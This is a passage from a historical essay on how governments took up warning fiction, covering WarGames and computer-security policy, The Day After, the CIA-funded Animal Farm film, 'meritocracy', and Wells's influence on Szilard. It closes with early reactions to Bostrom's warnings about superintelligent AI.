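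The CIA kept a version of that draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). On the attached routing sheet, a CIA official noted that adding "automated information systems," meaning computers, significantly changed the policy's scope, and that the NSA's role was controversial. The official did not mention the film or Reagan's question. Latham may still have shaped the NSA's draft or later versions, but he did not write the policy from scratch.

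The CIA (1984) objected strongly to a later version. It expected the NSA to have a "predominant role" in deciding how the government used computers, and feared that departments would lose the right to buy their own word processors. It also thought the Attorney General should consider whether a military agency could properly try to protect private systems.

Reagan signed the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on September 17. It made the director of the NSA "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, with authority to examine those systems for weaknesses and to approve security standards. A new interagency committee would write the detailed policies. Latham's office would chair it, and NSA staff would serve as its secretariat. The rules covered classified information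 and a new category, "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

For private systems, the signed directive told the government only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" their owners. Kaplan greatly overstates its reach when he describes it as putting the NSA in charge of every computer in the country, "government, business and personal." An undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* had called the protection of certain private-sector information "a key national responsibility," but the final version reduced this to an offer of help.

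### What Congress did

Congress dealt with hacking separately. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that clips of *WarGames* were played at key committee hearings and that the film was cited there as a realistic picture of the threat. New America's article, apparently also by Bankston, repeats the point about the clips. Stephanie Schulte, a scholar whom Mandel quotes, calls the film's reception a "media panic" in which every major American news organization asked officials whether the plot could come true.

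In October 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against hacking, as part of a larger crime bill. The law made it a crime to enter a computer without authorization to obtain defense secrets or financial records, or to interfere with a government computer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 revised this law and added offenses for computer fraud, damaging data and trafficking in passwords. The 1986 act is still the main federal law against hacking.

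The 1984 crime law came out of Congress's own hearings, though New America implies that Vessey's answer to Reagan led to it as well as to the directive. The directive was an order to federal agencies and carried no criminal penalties. Showing a film clip to support a bill counts as uptake, but members of Congress used only the break-in. The law would probably have made David Lightman, the film's hero, a criminal.

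Congress next worried about the NSA. Civilian agencies were already responsible for securing the government's civilian computers. Under the Brooks Act, the work of Texas congressman Jack Brooks, the White House budget office oversaw how the government managed its computers, and the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian laboratory, wrote the security standards. NSDD-145 now required the Bureau to submit any standard related to national security to a steering group under the president's national security adviser.

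In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, Warren Reed (1985) testified to a House subcommittee for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. He thought the directive was a step in the right direction. But nobody had defined "sensitive" information, and the word might cover flight safety records at the Federal Aviation Administration or monetary policy at the Federal Reserve. Ten of the new committee's 22 members came from the Defense Department, and Reed reminded the subcommittee of the traditional notion that the military should not interfere unnecessarily in civilian agencies.

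Kaplan presents Brooks as a fiery civil libertarian who refused to let an agency barred from spying on Americans control their computers. That seems fair, but Brooks was also defending an arrangement his own law had created.

He got most of what he wanted in the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The act made the Bureau responsible for standards on unclassified federal computers and gave the NSA an advisory role. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (February 1987 testimony) found that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who should protect federal computers.

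Popular accounts exaggerate the defeat. Sullivan writes that the opposition "eventually killed the directive," and MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns prevented the new committee from ever forming. But in 1985 Warren Reed could list the committee's members and knew of working groups under the directive. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* under the same directive. The White House replaced it in 1990 with a directive that applied only to national security systems, which left the NSA with authority over military and intelligence computers but not civilian ones.

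### Who launches the missiles

No policy on automated launch from the period is known to cite *WarGames*. The released text of NSDD-145 does not mention missiles or which decisions people should keep for themselves. Censors cut passage 12 from that text. In the undated draft, paragraph 12 was about foreign governments buying or leasing property from which they could intercept American communications, so the missing passage was probably about that too. The computer crime laws do not cover launch authority either.

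Lewis disagrees. He told MEL Magazine that both superpowers took their systems further offline after Reagan saw the film, and that "more humans were put in the loop." He offers no document or date for this, and he has an interest in the film's reputation because he was the model for its hero.

Weinberg makes a more modest claim. He writes that *WarGames* was the only film he ever knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president, but that it reinforced a fear of nuclear accidents Reagan already had. People more often credit *The Day After*, a television film of the same year, with a larger effect. Weinberg connects Reagan's fear of accidents to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield that critics called "Star Wars." Reagan announced it in March 1983, before he saw *WarGames*, so the film cannot have inspired it. A working shield might stop a missile launched by accident,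 but it would not keep people in charge of launching.

Formal commitments to human control came much later, from a defense review and from diplomacy over military uses of AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control such decisions. Neither statement mentions the film.

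There is no sign that the film's second warning led anyone to write a policy against handing missiles to a computer. That may be only weak evidence that nobody listened, because the United States had not done so in 1983, and officials who agreed with Lasker only had to leave things as they were. But Hartinger's complaint, if Lasker remembers it correctly, suggests that there was pressure toward automation for a policy to resist.

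Judged by what Lasker and Badham said the film was about, the uptake was redirected. Officials addressed intruders but not the delegation of a launch decision to a machine. "Partial" fits less well, although a secure computer would have kept David out and prevented this particular crisis. The WOPR would still have controlled the missiles, and a false alarm or a faulty switch could have started the same war. The uptake was not reversed, because nobody used the film to argue for automated launch.

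### Whether the rules would have come anyway

Specialists had worried about computer security for years, and the government already had rules on it. Carter had issued his telecommunications directive in 1977, and in 1978 the budget office told federal agencies to set up computer security programs. NSA's *NACSI No. 6002* cites a May 1982 policy on protecting telecommunications that carried unclassified information related to national security. Less than two weeks before that policy, GAO had published a report calling federal information systems "highly vulnerable" to fraud and abuse.

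The Reagan administration was also replacing Carter's directives in this area regardless of the film. On June 13, 1983, the White House's *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983) replaced another Carter directive, on keeping communications working in wartime. This was five days after Reagan questioned Vessey, too soon to have been a response. The 1977 directive was an obvious one to replace as well, and the group that met in August had the task of rewriting it.

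The film probably did not create NSDD-145, since some new directive on protecting communications was likely in any case, but it may have affected the directive's contents. The old policy was about telecommunications. The new one added computers, a change the CIA's official noticed in September, three months after the president had asked whether a boy could break into one. The timing suggests a link, but the NSA had its own reasons to want computers included, and GAO had been asking for better rules on them. A paper from the working group that referred to Reagan's question would settle the matter, but none has come to light. People who worked on the directive told Warren Reed that getting it issued at all had been "an uphill struggle", so the president's personal interest would have helped.

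The film's effect on the crime law is also hard to separate from the effect of real break-ins. In the same summer, the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young men from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress would therefore have had a real case to discuss without the film. *WarGames* gave members a vivid and familiar way to explain the danger, so it probably led them to pass the law sooner and helped make the teenage hacker its target.

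The earlier expertise is also evidence for the film's influence. Ware had published his warning in 1967, and Kaplan writes that it went unheeded for decades. Vessey could answer within a week because people like Latham, a longtime friend of Ware's, already knew the answer, but nobody had got the president to ask. Bankston thinks a Hollywood film raised the issue more effectively than years of telling the Defense Department directly. From Ware's standpoint, the film's influence was not misdirected, since officials finally took up the problem he had described.

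## Warnings used for purposes their authors rejected

On the morning of Columbus Day 1983, four months after seeing *WarGames*, President Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, another film about nuclear war, at Camp David. The ABC television network planned to broadcast it on November 20. The film follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, who go about their work and prepare for a wedding until American missiles rise from silos in the nearby fields. Soviet warheads land soon afterwards. Many survivors of the blast die slowly of radiation sickness, and the government is no help. Farmers scoff when it asks them to scrape several inches of poisoned soil off their land and replant.

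In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, Reagan called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed." He wrote that his reaction was one of "having to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. By a deterrent he meant an arsenal strong enough that the Soviet Union would not dare attack. So he accepted the danger the film showed and took it as a reason to keep the weapons.

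### What the makers of The Day After wanted

Director Nicholas Meyer, writer Edward Hume and Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who had the idea for *The Day After*, all described the film as apolitical, a kind of public service announcement. Overpeck (2012) points out in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* that ABC had a commercial reason for saying so, since advertisers avoid controversy. The filmmakers turned down the Defense Department's help when it insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. But they also cut a reference to the Pershing II, a nuclear missile that the United States was about to place in West Germany.

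Hume's list of sources was less neutral. It included Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, Helen Caldicott's *Nuclear Madness* and a short film that activists were already showing at meetings for a nuclear freeze, which would have halted the growth of both superpowers' arsenals. As the broadcast approached, Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar." Overpeck thinks Meyer was referring to the administration's claims that Americans could survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a Defense Department official, had recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it."

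Meyer's remarks before the broadcast show that he wanted to discredit the idea of a survivable nuclear war, but he did not propose a specific policy in them. Freeze groups did, and they organized viewing parties and vigils around the film. The conservative editor William F. Buckley attributed a further aim to the film's writer, Hume, that people should "question the value of defending this country with a nuclear arsenal." Buckley quoted this while attacking the film, but it is consistent with Hume's reading list.

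### How the White House took the film over

Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, saw the film on November 2 and wrote the next day to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. His memo is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *The Day After* (2022), a scan of Meese's folder on the film. Hopkins thought the film was powerful enough to affect public opinion. He wanted the administration to limit the damage or "take advantage of the film" to promote national security, and suggested that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the broadcast.

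In the speech Hopkins drafted, Reagan would tell viewers not to despair at what they were about to see and blame the Soviet Union for the stalled arms talks. He would tell people who thought the film proved the need for a freeze that "nothing could be further from the truth." He would argue that a freeze would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities, so everything in the film could still happen. It would also make a Soviet lead permanent and leave Moscow with no reason to negotiate cuts. Reagan would then offer his planned missile shield as the hope that such attacks would be impossible "some day soon," and insist on a powerful deterrent in the meantime.

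Hopkins also drafted a newspaper article advising supporters of a strong defense how to respond. He told them not to mock the dialogue, attack ABC or argue about how bad a nuclear war would be. He conceded that nobody could win one, and called the film a "remarkable opportunity" because it settled that question. He then rewrote the plot of Meyer's film so that a freeze causes the war. In his version, Reagan declares a freeze on the morning after the broadcast and promises never to deploy the Pershings. The Soviets, emboldened, close off West Berlin, as they do in the film. NATO uses a nuclear weapon to stop their army, and the war ends as it does in the film, with the two sides destroying each other.

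The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Popular Media, 1980s* (2022), an index of White House files, lists a folder of *Washington Times* articles by Hopkins and by George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, dated November 21, so Hopkins probably got his article into print. Reagan seems never to have given the speech. His diary entry for the day of the broadcast mentions an Errol Flynn film but not *The Day After* (Reagan 1983).

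Reagan had adopted the same approach, though. Two days before the broadcast, he noted in his diary that Secretary of State George Shultz would appear on ABC straight after the film (Reagan, 1983). "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda," he wrote, "but we're going to take it over" and say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing." Nobody involved with *The Jungle* or *WarGames* left such a plain statement of intent. It is uncertain whether Reagan got the idea from Hopkins, since Hopkins's memo went to Meese.

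Shultz kept to the plan, according to an unofficial transcript, *Discussion panel held immediately after the broadcast of The Day After* (2016). The host, Ted Koppel, asked whether the film showed the future as it would be or only as it might be. Shultz answered that it was "not the future at all." He said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, which had been the basis of American policy for decades. He thought it supported Reagan against critics of his efforts to reduce arms, and that Americans should be "rallying around." He may not have been very persuasive. *From the Editors* (1983), in MERIP's left-wing magazine on the Middle East, described him as ashen and said he "mumbled unconvincingly."

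Buckley, who was on the panel that followed, complained that Shultz had missed the film's purpose, which Buckley said was to weaken the country. Then the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a real war would be worse than the film, because smoke and dust would darken and freeze most of the planet for months, and humanity might die out. Buckley called this "very good news," since the Soviets would never strike first if they knew it meant their own extinction. Sagan agreed with him on that.

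On November 22 Reagan told reporters that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know." Nuclear war would be horrible, he said, "which is why we're doing what we're doing." NATO had decided in 1979 to station Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe if arms talks failed. The West German parliament confirmed the deployment on the day Reagan spoke. The first Pershings arrived the next day, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on such missiles. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect of the film on Reagan's foreign policy.

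White House officials used a film based largely on antinuclear literature to justify keeping the nuclear arsenal and adding to it. The deployment had been in preparation for four years and would have gone ahead anyway, so their use of the film didn't change the policy. Meyer did see the White House give up one claim he despised, that a nuclear war could be won, since Hopkins would not defend it. But Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that such a war could not be won, so little of that change can be credited to the film either.

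### What the film did to its viewers

About 100 million Americans saw the broadcast. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys that evening, before and after the film. They also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. Views on arms and nuclear war did not shift noticeably, and no new movement formed. The one surprise was that Reagan benefited, which they called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll that found no change in support for the freeze, but this is probably the same survey rather than independent confirmation.

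A survey completed in one evening can only measure first reactions. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned household members two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial effects, which they thought the opinion polls had missed by asking mainly about government policy. People thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

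Many of these changes appeared throughout the sample, including among people who had not watched, so Schofield and Pavelchak thought the publicity had contributed. Without a group that had escaped the publicity, they could not fully separate its effects from the film's. People who intend to protest also may never do so. The two studies are compatible, because people can become more frightened without changing their minds about missiles. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, reports that the public's sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982, so alarm was already subsiding when the film came out.

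### Whether it led to the 1987 missile treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Pershing IIs. If the film led to this treaty, it succeeded far more than the events of November 1983 suggest. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) attributes a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy to the events of autumn 1983, including his viewing of the film. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* claims that Reagan acknowledged in his autobiography that the film had put him on the path to the treaty. Mental Floss calls the connection "longstanding speculation."

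Overpeck reads the same autobiography differently. In his account, Reagan remembered being depressed and resolving to keep a deterrent. After learning that military people on both sides thought a nuclear war was winnable, Reagan ordered faster work on the missile shield. This agrees with Reagan's diary from October 1983. There is also a story that Reagan sent Meyer a telegram after a summit crediting the film with a part in it, but Meyer said in 2010 that this was a myth.

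The timing also counts against the claim. Reagan proposed eliminating this class of missile in November 1981, two years before the broadcast, and Hopkins mentioned the offer in his draft speech. After the film, the two governments did not return to arms talks for more than a year. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that an agreement on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile defense program. These events can explain the treaty without the film.

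The weaker claim that the film contributed to Reagan's more conciliatory public stance in January 1984 is harder to dismiss. In the same diary entry in which he planned to take the film over, he recorded a talk with Shultz about opening channels to the Soviets, whom he thought "paranoid about being attacked." He also described a briefing that day on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack as "most sobering." He had asked for that plan in October 1981, so he was already thinking about the subject before the film. Military History Now itself describes him as a nuclear abolitionist who had hidden his views, which is hard to reconcile with a stark reversal.

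Reagan's fear of nuclear war was genuine, but it does not explain which policy he chose. In 1983 he saw it as a reason to deploy the Pershing missiles, build a missile shield and negotiate reductions. Evidence that the film frightened him therefore does not show that it led him to the treaty.

The treaty also makes it harder to claim that the White House drew the wrong lesson. A freeze in 1983 would have kept the Pershings out of Germany but left existing Soviet missiles in place, while the treaty eliminated both. Reagan believed that the Pershings were needed to get the Soviets to return to negotiations. If he was right, the deployment helped produce more disarmament than the freeze would have, but if Gorbachev would have agreed anyway, the deployment added some dangerous years without any benefit. Either way, the filmmakers' opponents could plausibly argue that their own policy was the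 way to avoid the film's ending.

### A new ending for Animal Farm

The White House had to work with *The Day After* as ABC broadcast it. The Central Intelligence Agency had more freedom with the film of George Orwell's *Animal Farm* because it secretly paid for the production.

Orwell's *Animal Farm* (1945) retells the Russian Revolution as a story about a farm. The animals drive out Mr. Jones, their drunken owner, and the pigs take charge. Napoleon, the pig who stands for Stalin, chases away his rival Snowball, who stands for Trotsky, and has other animals killed. At the end the pigs walk on two legs and play cards with the neighboring farmers. The other animals, watching through the window, can no longer tell the pigs from the men.

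After Orwell died in January 1950, the CIA's covert-action branch, the Office of Policy Coordination, worked through an American producer, Louis de Rochemont, to make a film of *Animal Farm*. De Rochemont acquired the rights from Orwell's widow and hired the London animators John Halas and Joy Batchelor, who seem not to have known where the money came from. E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer known for his part in the Watergate burglary, revealed the agency's role in a 1974 memoir. Frances Stonor Saunders, in *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999), and Daniel Leab, in *Orwell Subverted* (2007), have since reconstructed the story from documents, and Leab doubts some of Hunt's claims about his own role.

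The 1954 film leaves the farmers out of the final scene, so the animals look through the window and see only pigs enjoying themselves. The donkey Benjamin then leads an attack on the farmhouse, and the animals overthrow Napoleon. Saunders argues that cutting the farmers removed Orwell's comparison between corrupt communists and capitalists, leaving communists as the only villains. In *The Guardian* in 2003, the animation historian Karl Cohen described another change, which the film's backers called for in a memo. They wanted Snowball to appear as a fanatic whose plans would have ended as badly as Napoleon's, so that viewers would not imagine a better kind of communism under Trotsky.

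Halas defended the new ending as a way of giving audiences some hope, and it partly fits Orwell's own explanation of the book. In a December 1946 letter to the American critic Dwight Macdonald, Orwell wrote that revolutions succeed only when the masses are alert and know how to "chuck out their leaders" once those leaders have done their job. The animals in the film eventually do this. But Orwell thought they should have acted at the beginning, when the pigs first kept the milk and apples for themselves, and his book ends with the consequences of the animals' failure to act. A successful revolt against the pigs alone suited a government that hoped to see communist rule overthrown in Eastern Europe.

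### What Orwell did oppose

Orwell himself opposed the Soviet Union, so the CIA did not reverse his view of it by using his work. He told Macdonald that he had intended *Animal Farm* primarily as a satire on the Russian Revolution. In his preface to a 1947 Ukrainian edition for refugees in Germany, he wrote that destroying "the Soviet myth" was essential to reviving the socialist movement. In May 1949 he gave the Information Research Department, a British government office that produced anticommunist propaganda, a list of people he considered too sympathetic to communism to write for it.

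Orwell opposed Moscow as a socialist. In the essay *Why I Write* (1946), he said that all his serious work since 1936 had been against totalitarianism and "for democratic socialism, as I understand it." He and the CIA both opposed Stalin, but they wanted different things from the book. Orwell wanted people to stop defending Soviet rule because he thought it discredited socialism, while the CIA wanted to weaken communism as a rival to the United States.

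Some American reviewers took George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a novel about a totalitarian Britain published in June 1949, as an attack on Britain's Labour government. The name of the novel's ruling ideology, Ingsoc, short for English Socialism, encouraged that reading. Orwell wrote that month to an official of the United Automobile Workers, an American union, that the book was "NOT intended as an attack on Socialism or on the British Labour Party," a party he supported. He said he had meant to expose the perversions to which a centralized economy is liable, and which communism and fascism had already partly realized. In another statement that month, issued by his publisher, he suggested that an American version of Ingsoc might be called "hundred per cent Americanism."

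Orwell wrote this correction within days of the book's publication. The book was still a warning to socialists, though, because many of them wanted a centralized economy and Orwell thought it could produce tyranny.

The film was a case of partial uptake. The CIA addressed one harm that Orwell cared about, Soviet tyranny, but dropped both his criticism of the capitalist farmers and his hope for a different socialism. It used the story to promote an anticommunist policy that the government had already chosen. The American reviewers who turned *Nineteen Eighty-Four* against Labour came closer to reversing Orwell's purpose, since he supported the party, but this was not uptake because they were not officials.

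Officials' attitudes to *Animal Farm* also depended on who their allies were. In 1944, when Britain and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany, an official at the British Ministry of Information advised the publisher Jonathan Cape not to publish the book, and Cape turned it down. In 1947, according to a letter from Orwell to the novelist Arthur Koestler, American authorities in Munich seized 1,500 copies of the Ukrainian edition and handed them to Soviet officials. By 1951, another part of the American government was paying for the cartoon version.

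### Michael Young's word for a bad society

Politicians took the word "meritocracy" from the title of *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) but not the book's argument. Its author, the sociologist Michael Young, had drafted the Labour Party's 1945 election manifesto. He wrote the book as an essay by a smug sociologist of the 2030s, also called Michael Young, who explains how Britain came to be ruled by its most intelligent people. In this Britain, the state tests children to find the bright ones and educates them separately. It defines merit as IQ plus effort and distributes power and pay accordingly.

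The danger comes from the system's fairness. In an aristocracy, poor people could tell themselves that the rich were just lucky in their parents. Under Young's meritocracy, the people at the top believe they deserve everything they have, and those at the bottom have official proof of their inferiority. Successful parents also find ways to pass on their position, and merit starts to become hereditary. Near the end, the narrator dismisses a growing revolt, and readers learn from a footnote that he was killed in it.

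Young included an alternative in a document he called the Chelsea Manifesto. It describes a society that would have no classes because it would value people for kindness, courage, imagination and generosity as well as for intelligence. The manifesto objects to treating one kind of ability as the measure of a person, but it does not call for handing out jobs at random.

Young often gets the credit for inventing the word "meritocracy," but the sociologist Alan Fox had used it in print in 1956, also as a criticism. Its meaning changed over the following decades. In 1973 the sociologist Daniel Bell wrote that post-industrial society was, in its logic, a meritocracy, and he defended rewarding achievement against those who wanted equal results. Tony Blair made the word part of Labour's own language, and in 1997, as prime minister, he told Commonwealth leaders approvingly that the new Britain was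 a meritocracy.

Young protested in *The Guardian* on June 29, 2001, under the headline "Down with meritocracy." He wrote that he was "sadly disappointed" by his book, which he called a satire "meant to be a warning," and asked Blair to drop the word or at least admit the downside. He still thought it sensible to appoint people to jobs on merit, but he opposed letting those who had one kind of merit harden into a new class without room for others. He also asked for higher income taxes on the rich and stronger local government.

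This protest came 43 years after the book and may have simplified its purpose. In his introduction to a 1994 edition, he had said the book presented the case for a meritocracy as well as the case against it. But the original text supports most of what he said in 2001. The narrator admires the system and is killed in a revolt against it, so the book is hard to read as a recommendation of that system.

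The politicians, most prominently Blair, used "meritocracy", Young's word for a bad society, to describe a good one. Bell and others had already made the word respectable. It is much less clear that the politicians used Young's book. No policy of Blair's is known to depend on it, and a politician could praise meritocracy without having heard of Young. British schools had been selecting children by examination at eleven since the 1940s, and governments would have kept promising to reward talent even without the word. The case therefore counts as reversed uptake only if borrowing a word from a work's title counts as using the work.

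Young died in January 2002. In September 2016 Theresa May, a Conservative prime minister, gave a speech proposing to allow new grammar schools, which select their pupils by examination. The speech was published as "Britain, the great meritocracy."

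## When a warning becomes a reason to build first

Tony Blair could praise meritocracy without believing any of Young's warning about it, but other people have acted against a warning because they believed it. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel about atomic war. Seven years later he helped persuade the American government to look into atomic bombs, because he was afraid Germany would get them first. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about AI in 2015.

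### Wells and Szilard

H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914, a few months before the First World War. In the novel, scientists learn to make elements radioactive in 1933, and atomic energy comes into industrial use. In 1956 England and France go to war with Germany and Austria, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. The bombs keep exploding long after they land, and looking down at one is like looking into "the crater of a small volcano" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum). A conference at Brissago then sets up a world government. Wells intended this as the remedy, and he argued for a world state for the rest of his life.

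Szilard, a Hungarian who taught physics in Berlin, read the book there. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), a transcript of tapes from about 1960, he recalled that it had made "a very great impression" on him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction." He also wrote in *England 1933*, a draft for his memoirs, that he had not taken it for a prophecy.

Szilard thought of the chain reaction in London in September 1933, after he had fled the Nazis. He had read in the newspapers that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called talk of industrial atomic power "moonshine." Szilard was pondering this on a walk when he realized there might be an element whose atoms split when a neutron hit them, each giving off two neutrons. Those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. In a large enough lump of the element, the reaction would sustain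 itself. He did not know of any such element, and he couldn't get other physicists interested.

In the spring of 1934, Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction. He later said he knew what it would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells," and he did not want the patent to become public. Only the British government could hold a secret patent, so he gave it to the Admiralty, which ran the navy. It stayed secret from 1936 until 1949.

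A letter from the time gives a slightly different picture. On March 17, 1934, five days after filing his first application, Szilard sent a copy of the novel to Sir Hugo Hirst of Britain's General Electric Company. His letter, which survives in the file General Electric Company (1934), recommended three paragraphs about the new source of energy and called the rest of the book rather boring. He thought writers might forecast the industrial uses of atomic physics better than scientists. He did not mention bombs, but he was unlikely to raise them with a businessman on holiday in Cannes.

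It is unclear when Szilard began to worry about weapons. According to the New York Review of Books, he thought at first only of generating power, but according to his own memoir draft, he thought of bombs from the start. The secrecy of the patent suggests he was worried by 1936 at the latest, and in a 1957 letter he gave violent explosions as his reason for the secrecy. The letter to Hirst shows he had Wells in mind within about six months of his walk in London. The novel may have affected him more than he remembered, but he never said it gave him the idea.

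Some later accounts say that H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* inspired Leo Szilard's nuclear work. The Nuclear Museum writes that it "triggered a fascination with atomic energy," and New World Encyclopedia's *Leó Szilárd* credits it with inspiring him to be the first scientist to examine seriously how nuclear weapons might work. According to Wikiwand's article on the novel, Wells met Szilard in 1929 and urged him to find an energy source that could take people to the stars. Szilard remembered having a similar conversation in 1932 with Otto Mandl, who held the German rights to Wells's books. Mandl thought that people would keep fighting wars unless they had some other heroic enterprise, such as leaving the earth. Szilard replied that if he came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* is more careful, naming Mandl and including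 Szilard's statement that he had considered the novel mere fiction.

### The fear of a German bomb

By December 1938 Szilard had failed to find a suitable element and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium. "H.G. Wells, here we come!" he said to himself, according to *America 1938 through November 1940*, another draft for his memoirs. He had the patent reinstated.

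He first tried restraint. If uranium gave off neutrons when it split, he wanted physicists in America, England and France to keep this secret, "lest the Germans developed the atomic bomb first." Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist in New York, had also thought of a chain reaction, but he put the chance of one at 10 percent and so replied "Nuts!" Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

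In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon at Columbia University. Fermi found them too, and agreed to hold back publication when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same discovery. Szilard argued that Joliot would agree to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their results, since they would know his results but he would not know theirs. Fermi no longer saw the point of secrecy, and the head of the physics department decided to publish.

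*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Katja Grace, who judged that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, but probably contributed to later censorship of nuclear research. In the spring of 1940, Columbia did withhold Fermi's measurement of how graphite absorbs neutrons.

Szilard had good reason to worry about Germany. About a month after Joliot's paper appeared, the German scientist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive. They said that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage.

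That summer Szilard calculated that uranium and graphite together would probably sustain a chain reaction. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner feared that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, so they went to Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Their plan to warn Belgium grew into a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. Szilard later explained that he and his colleagues had thought the only way to keep Germany from dropping atomic bombs on them was to have bombs ready themselves.

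There is no sign that Roosevelt or his officials used Wells's novel, so it was not taken up in the way *WarGames* and *The Day After* were. The novel affected the government only through Szilard, whose own influence is easy to overstate. The committee that Roosevelt appointed promised $6,000 for research. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. He credited British scientists with making the case that a bomb was practical. Fermi and Joliot had thought of the chain reaction independently. The United States would probably have started a bomb project without Wells, and perhaps without Szilard, though somewhat later.

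In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard no longer knew what the project was for. He wrote a memorandum warning of an arms race with Russia and calling for international controls. Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it, and President Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes asked how Congress could be expected to pay for more atomic research if it saw no results from the two billion dollars already spent. Byrnes also thought that Russia might be "more manageable" if American military might impressed it. Szilard, who had wanted the bomb as protection against Germany, was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea of using it to put pressure on Russia.

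In early July, Szilard asked Truman in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war." The petition drew 59 signatures at the project's Chicago laboratory, but he rewrote it to win broader support. In the new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers accepted that the country might have to use the bomb if it published its surrender terms and Japan refused them. They wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but Germany's defeat had averted this danger. They argued that America's lead in atomic power "brings with it the obligation of restraint." The United States bombed Hiroshima less than three weeks after the second petition.

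By then Szilard had also come to agree with Wells about the remedy. When the president of the University of Chicago asked him that spring what the bomb would eventually lead to, Szilard said that the world would have to live under one government.

### The founding of AI laboratories

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because its makers might be unable to control it. He wanted researchers to solve this problem before anyone built such a machine, and he preferred collaboration to a race. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book a "curious" work of nonfiction to find on the best-seller list.

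The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl, but the rest is argument. Most of the warnings that influenced the founders of AI companies were nonfiction as well. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that people kept bringing up science fiction novels and films when discussing machine intelligence. These warnings mostly fall outside the definition of warning fiction, and the founders were not officials. But the founders show how a person can accept a warning about a technology and conclude that they should build it.

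In his early 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, without caring much about them either way.

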